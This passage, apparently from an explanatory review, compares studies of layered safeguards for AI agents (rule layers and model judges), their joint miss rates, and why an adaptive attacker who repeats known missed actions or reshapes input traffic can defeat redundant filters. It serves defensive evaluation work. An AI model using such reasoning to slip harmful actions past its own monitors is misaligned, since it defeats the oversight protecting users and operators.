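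The studies also tested different kinds of safeguard. Yang's rule layer searches the text of an action, and the judges are separate models, so neither depends on the agent's own refusals. All seven of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards protect the same model, so their failure rates depend partly on that model's willingness to answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test handwritten rules comparable to Yang's. Yang's results are evidence that rules and judges can miss different actions in a mixed test set, but they do not show what would happen if an attacker searched for actions that both miss.

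A joint miss rate is an average over a particular distribution of inputs. The rule layer and the Opus judge jointly missed 7 of Yang's 560 harmful actions, or 1.25%. An attacker who sent 100 actions drawn independently at random from a large collection of the same kind would have about a 72% chance of getting at least one past both filters. An attacker who knew one of the seven missed actions could send it repeatedly and succeed every time, as long as the filters gave the same verdicts. Both filters would then miss every action, so φ would be undefined.

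A simple inequality shows how much a change in the inputs can matter. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in the test and Q(x) its probability in the attacker's traffic. If Q(x) is never more than B times P(x), then

joint miss rate under attack ≤ B × joint miss rate in the test.

If the measured joint miss rate is 1.25%, an attacker who can make some inputs 80 times as common may be able to raise it to 100%. If the attacker uses an input that could not have occurred in the test, P(x) is zero and no finite B exists. The inequality holds for any value of φ, so even independent misses in the test do not limit the joint miss rate that an unrestricted attacker can cause.

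Alotaibi and Ahmed cite Littlewood and Strigini (2004), who in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* extended the study of redundant systems to cases where an adversary is the common cause of failure. They point out that reliability models for redundant components assume a fixed, though possibly unknown, distribution of demands. An attacker who learns what the safeguards have in common can change that distribution. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend reporting the attack and the protected model with every estimate, and treating an estimate from a weaker attacker as an upper limit on how diverse the safeguards are.
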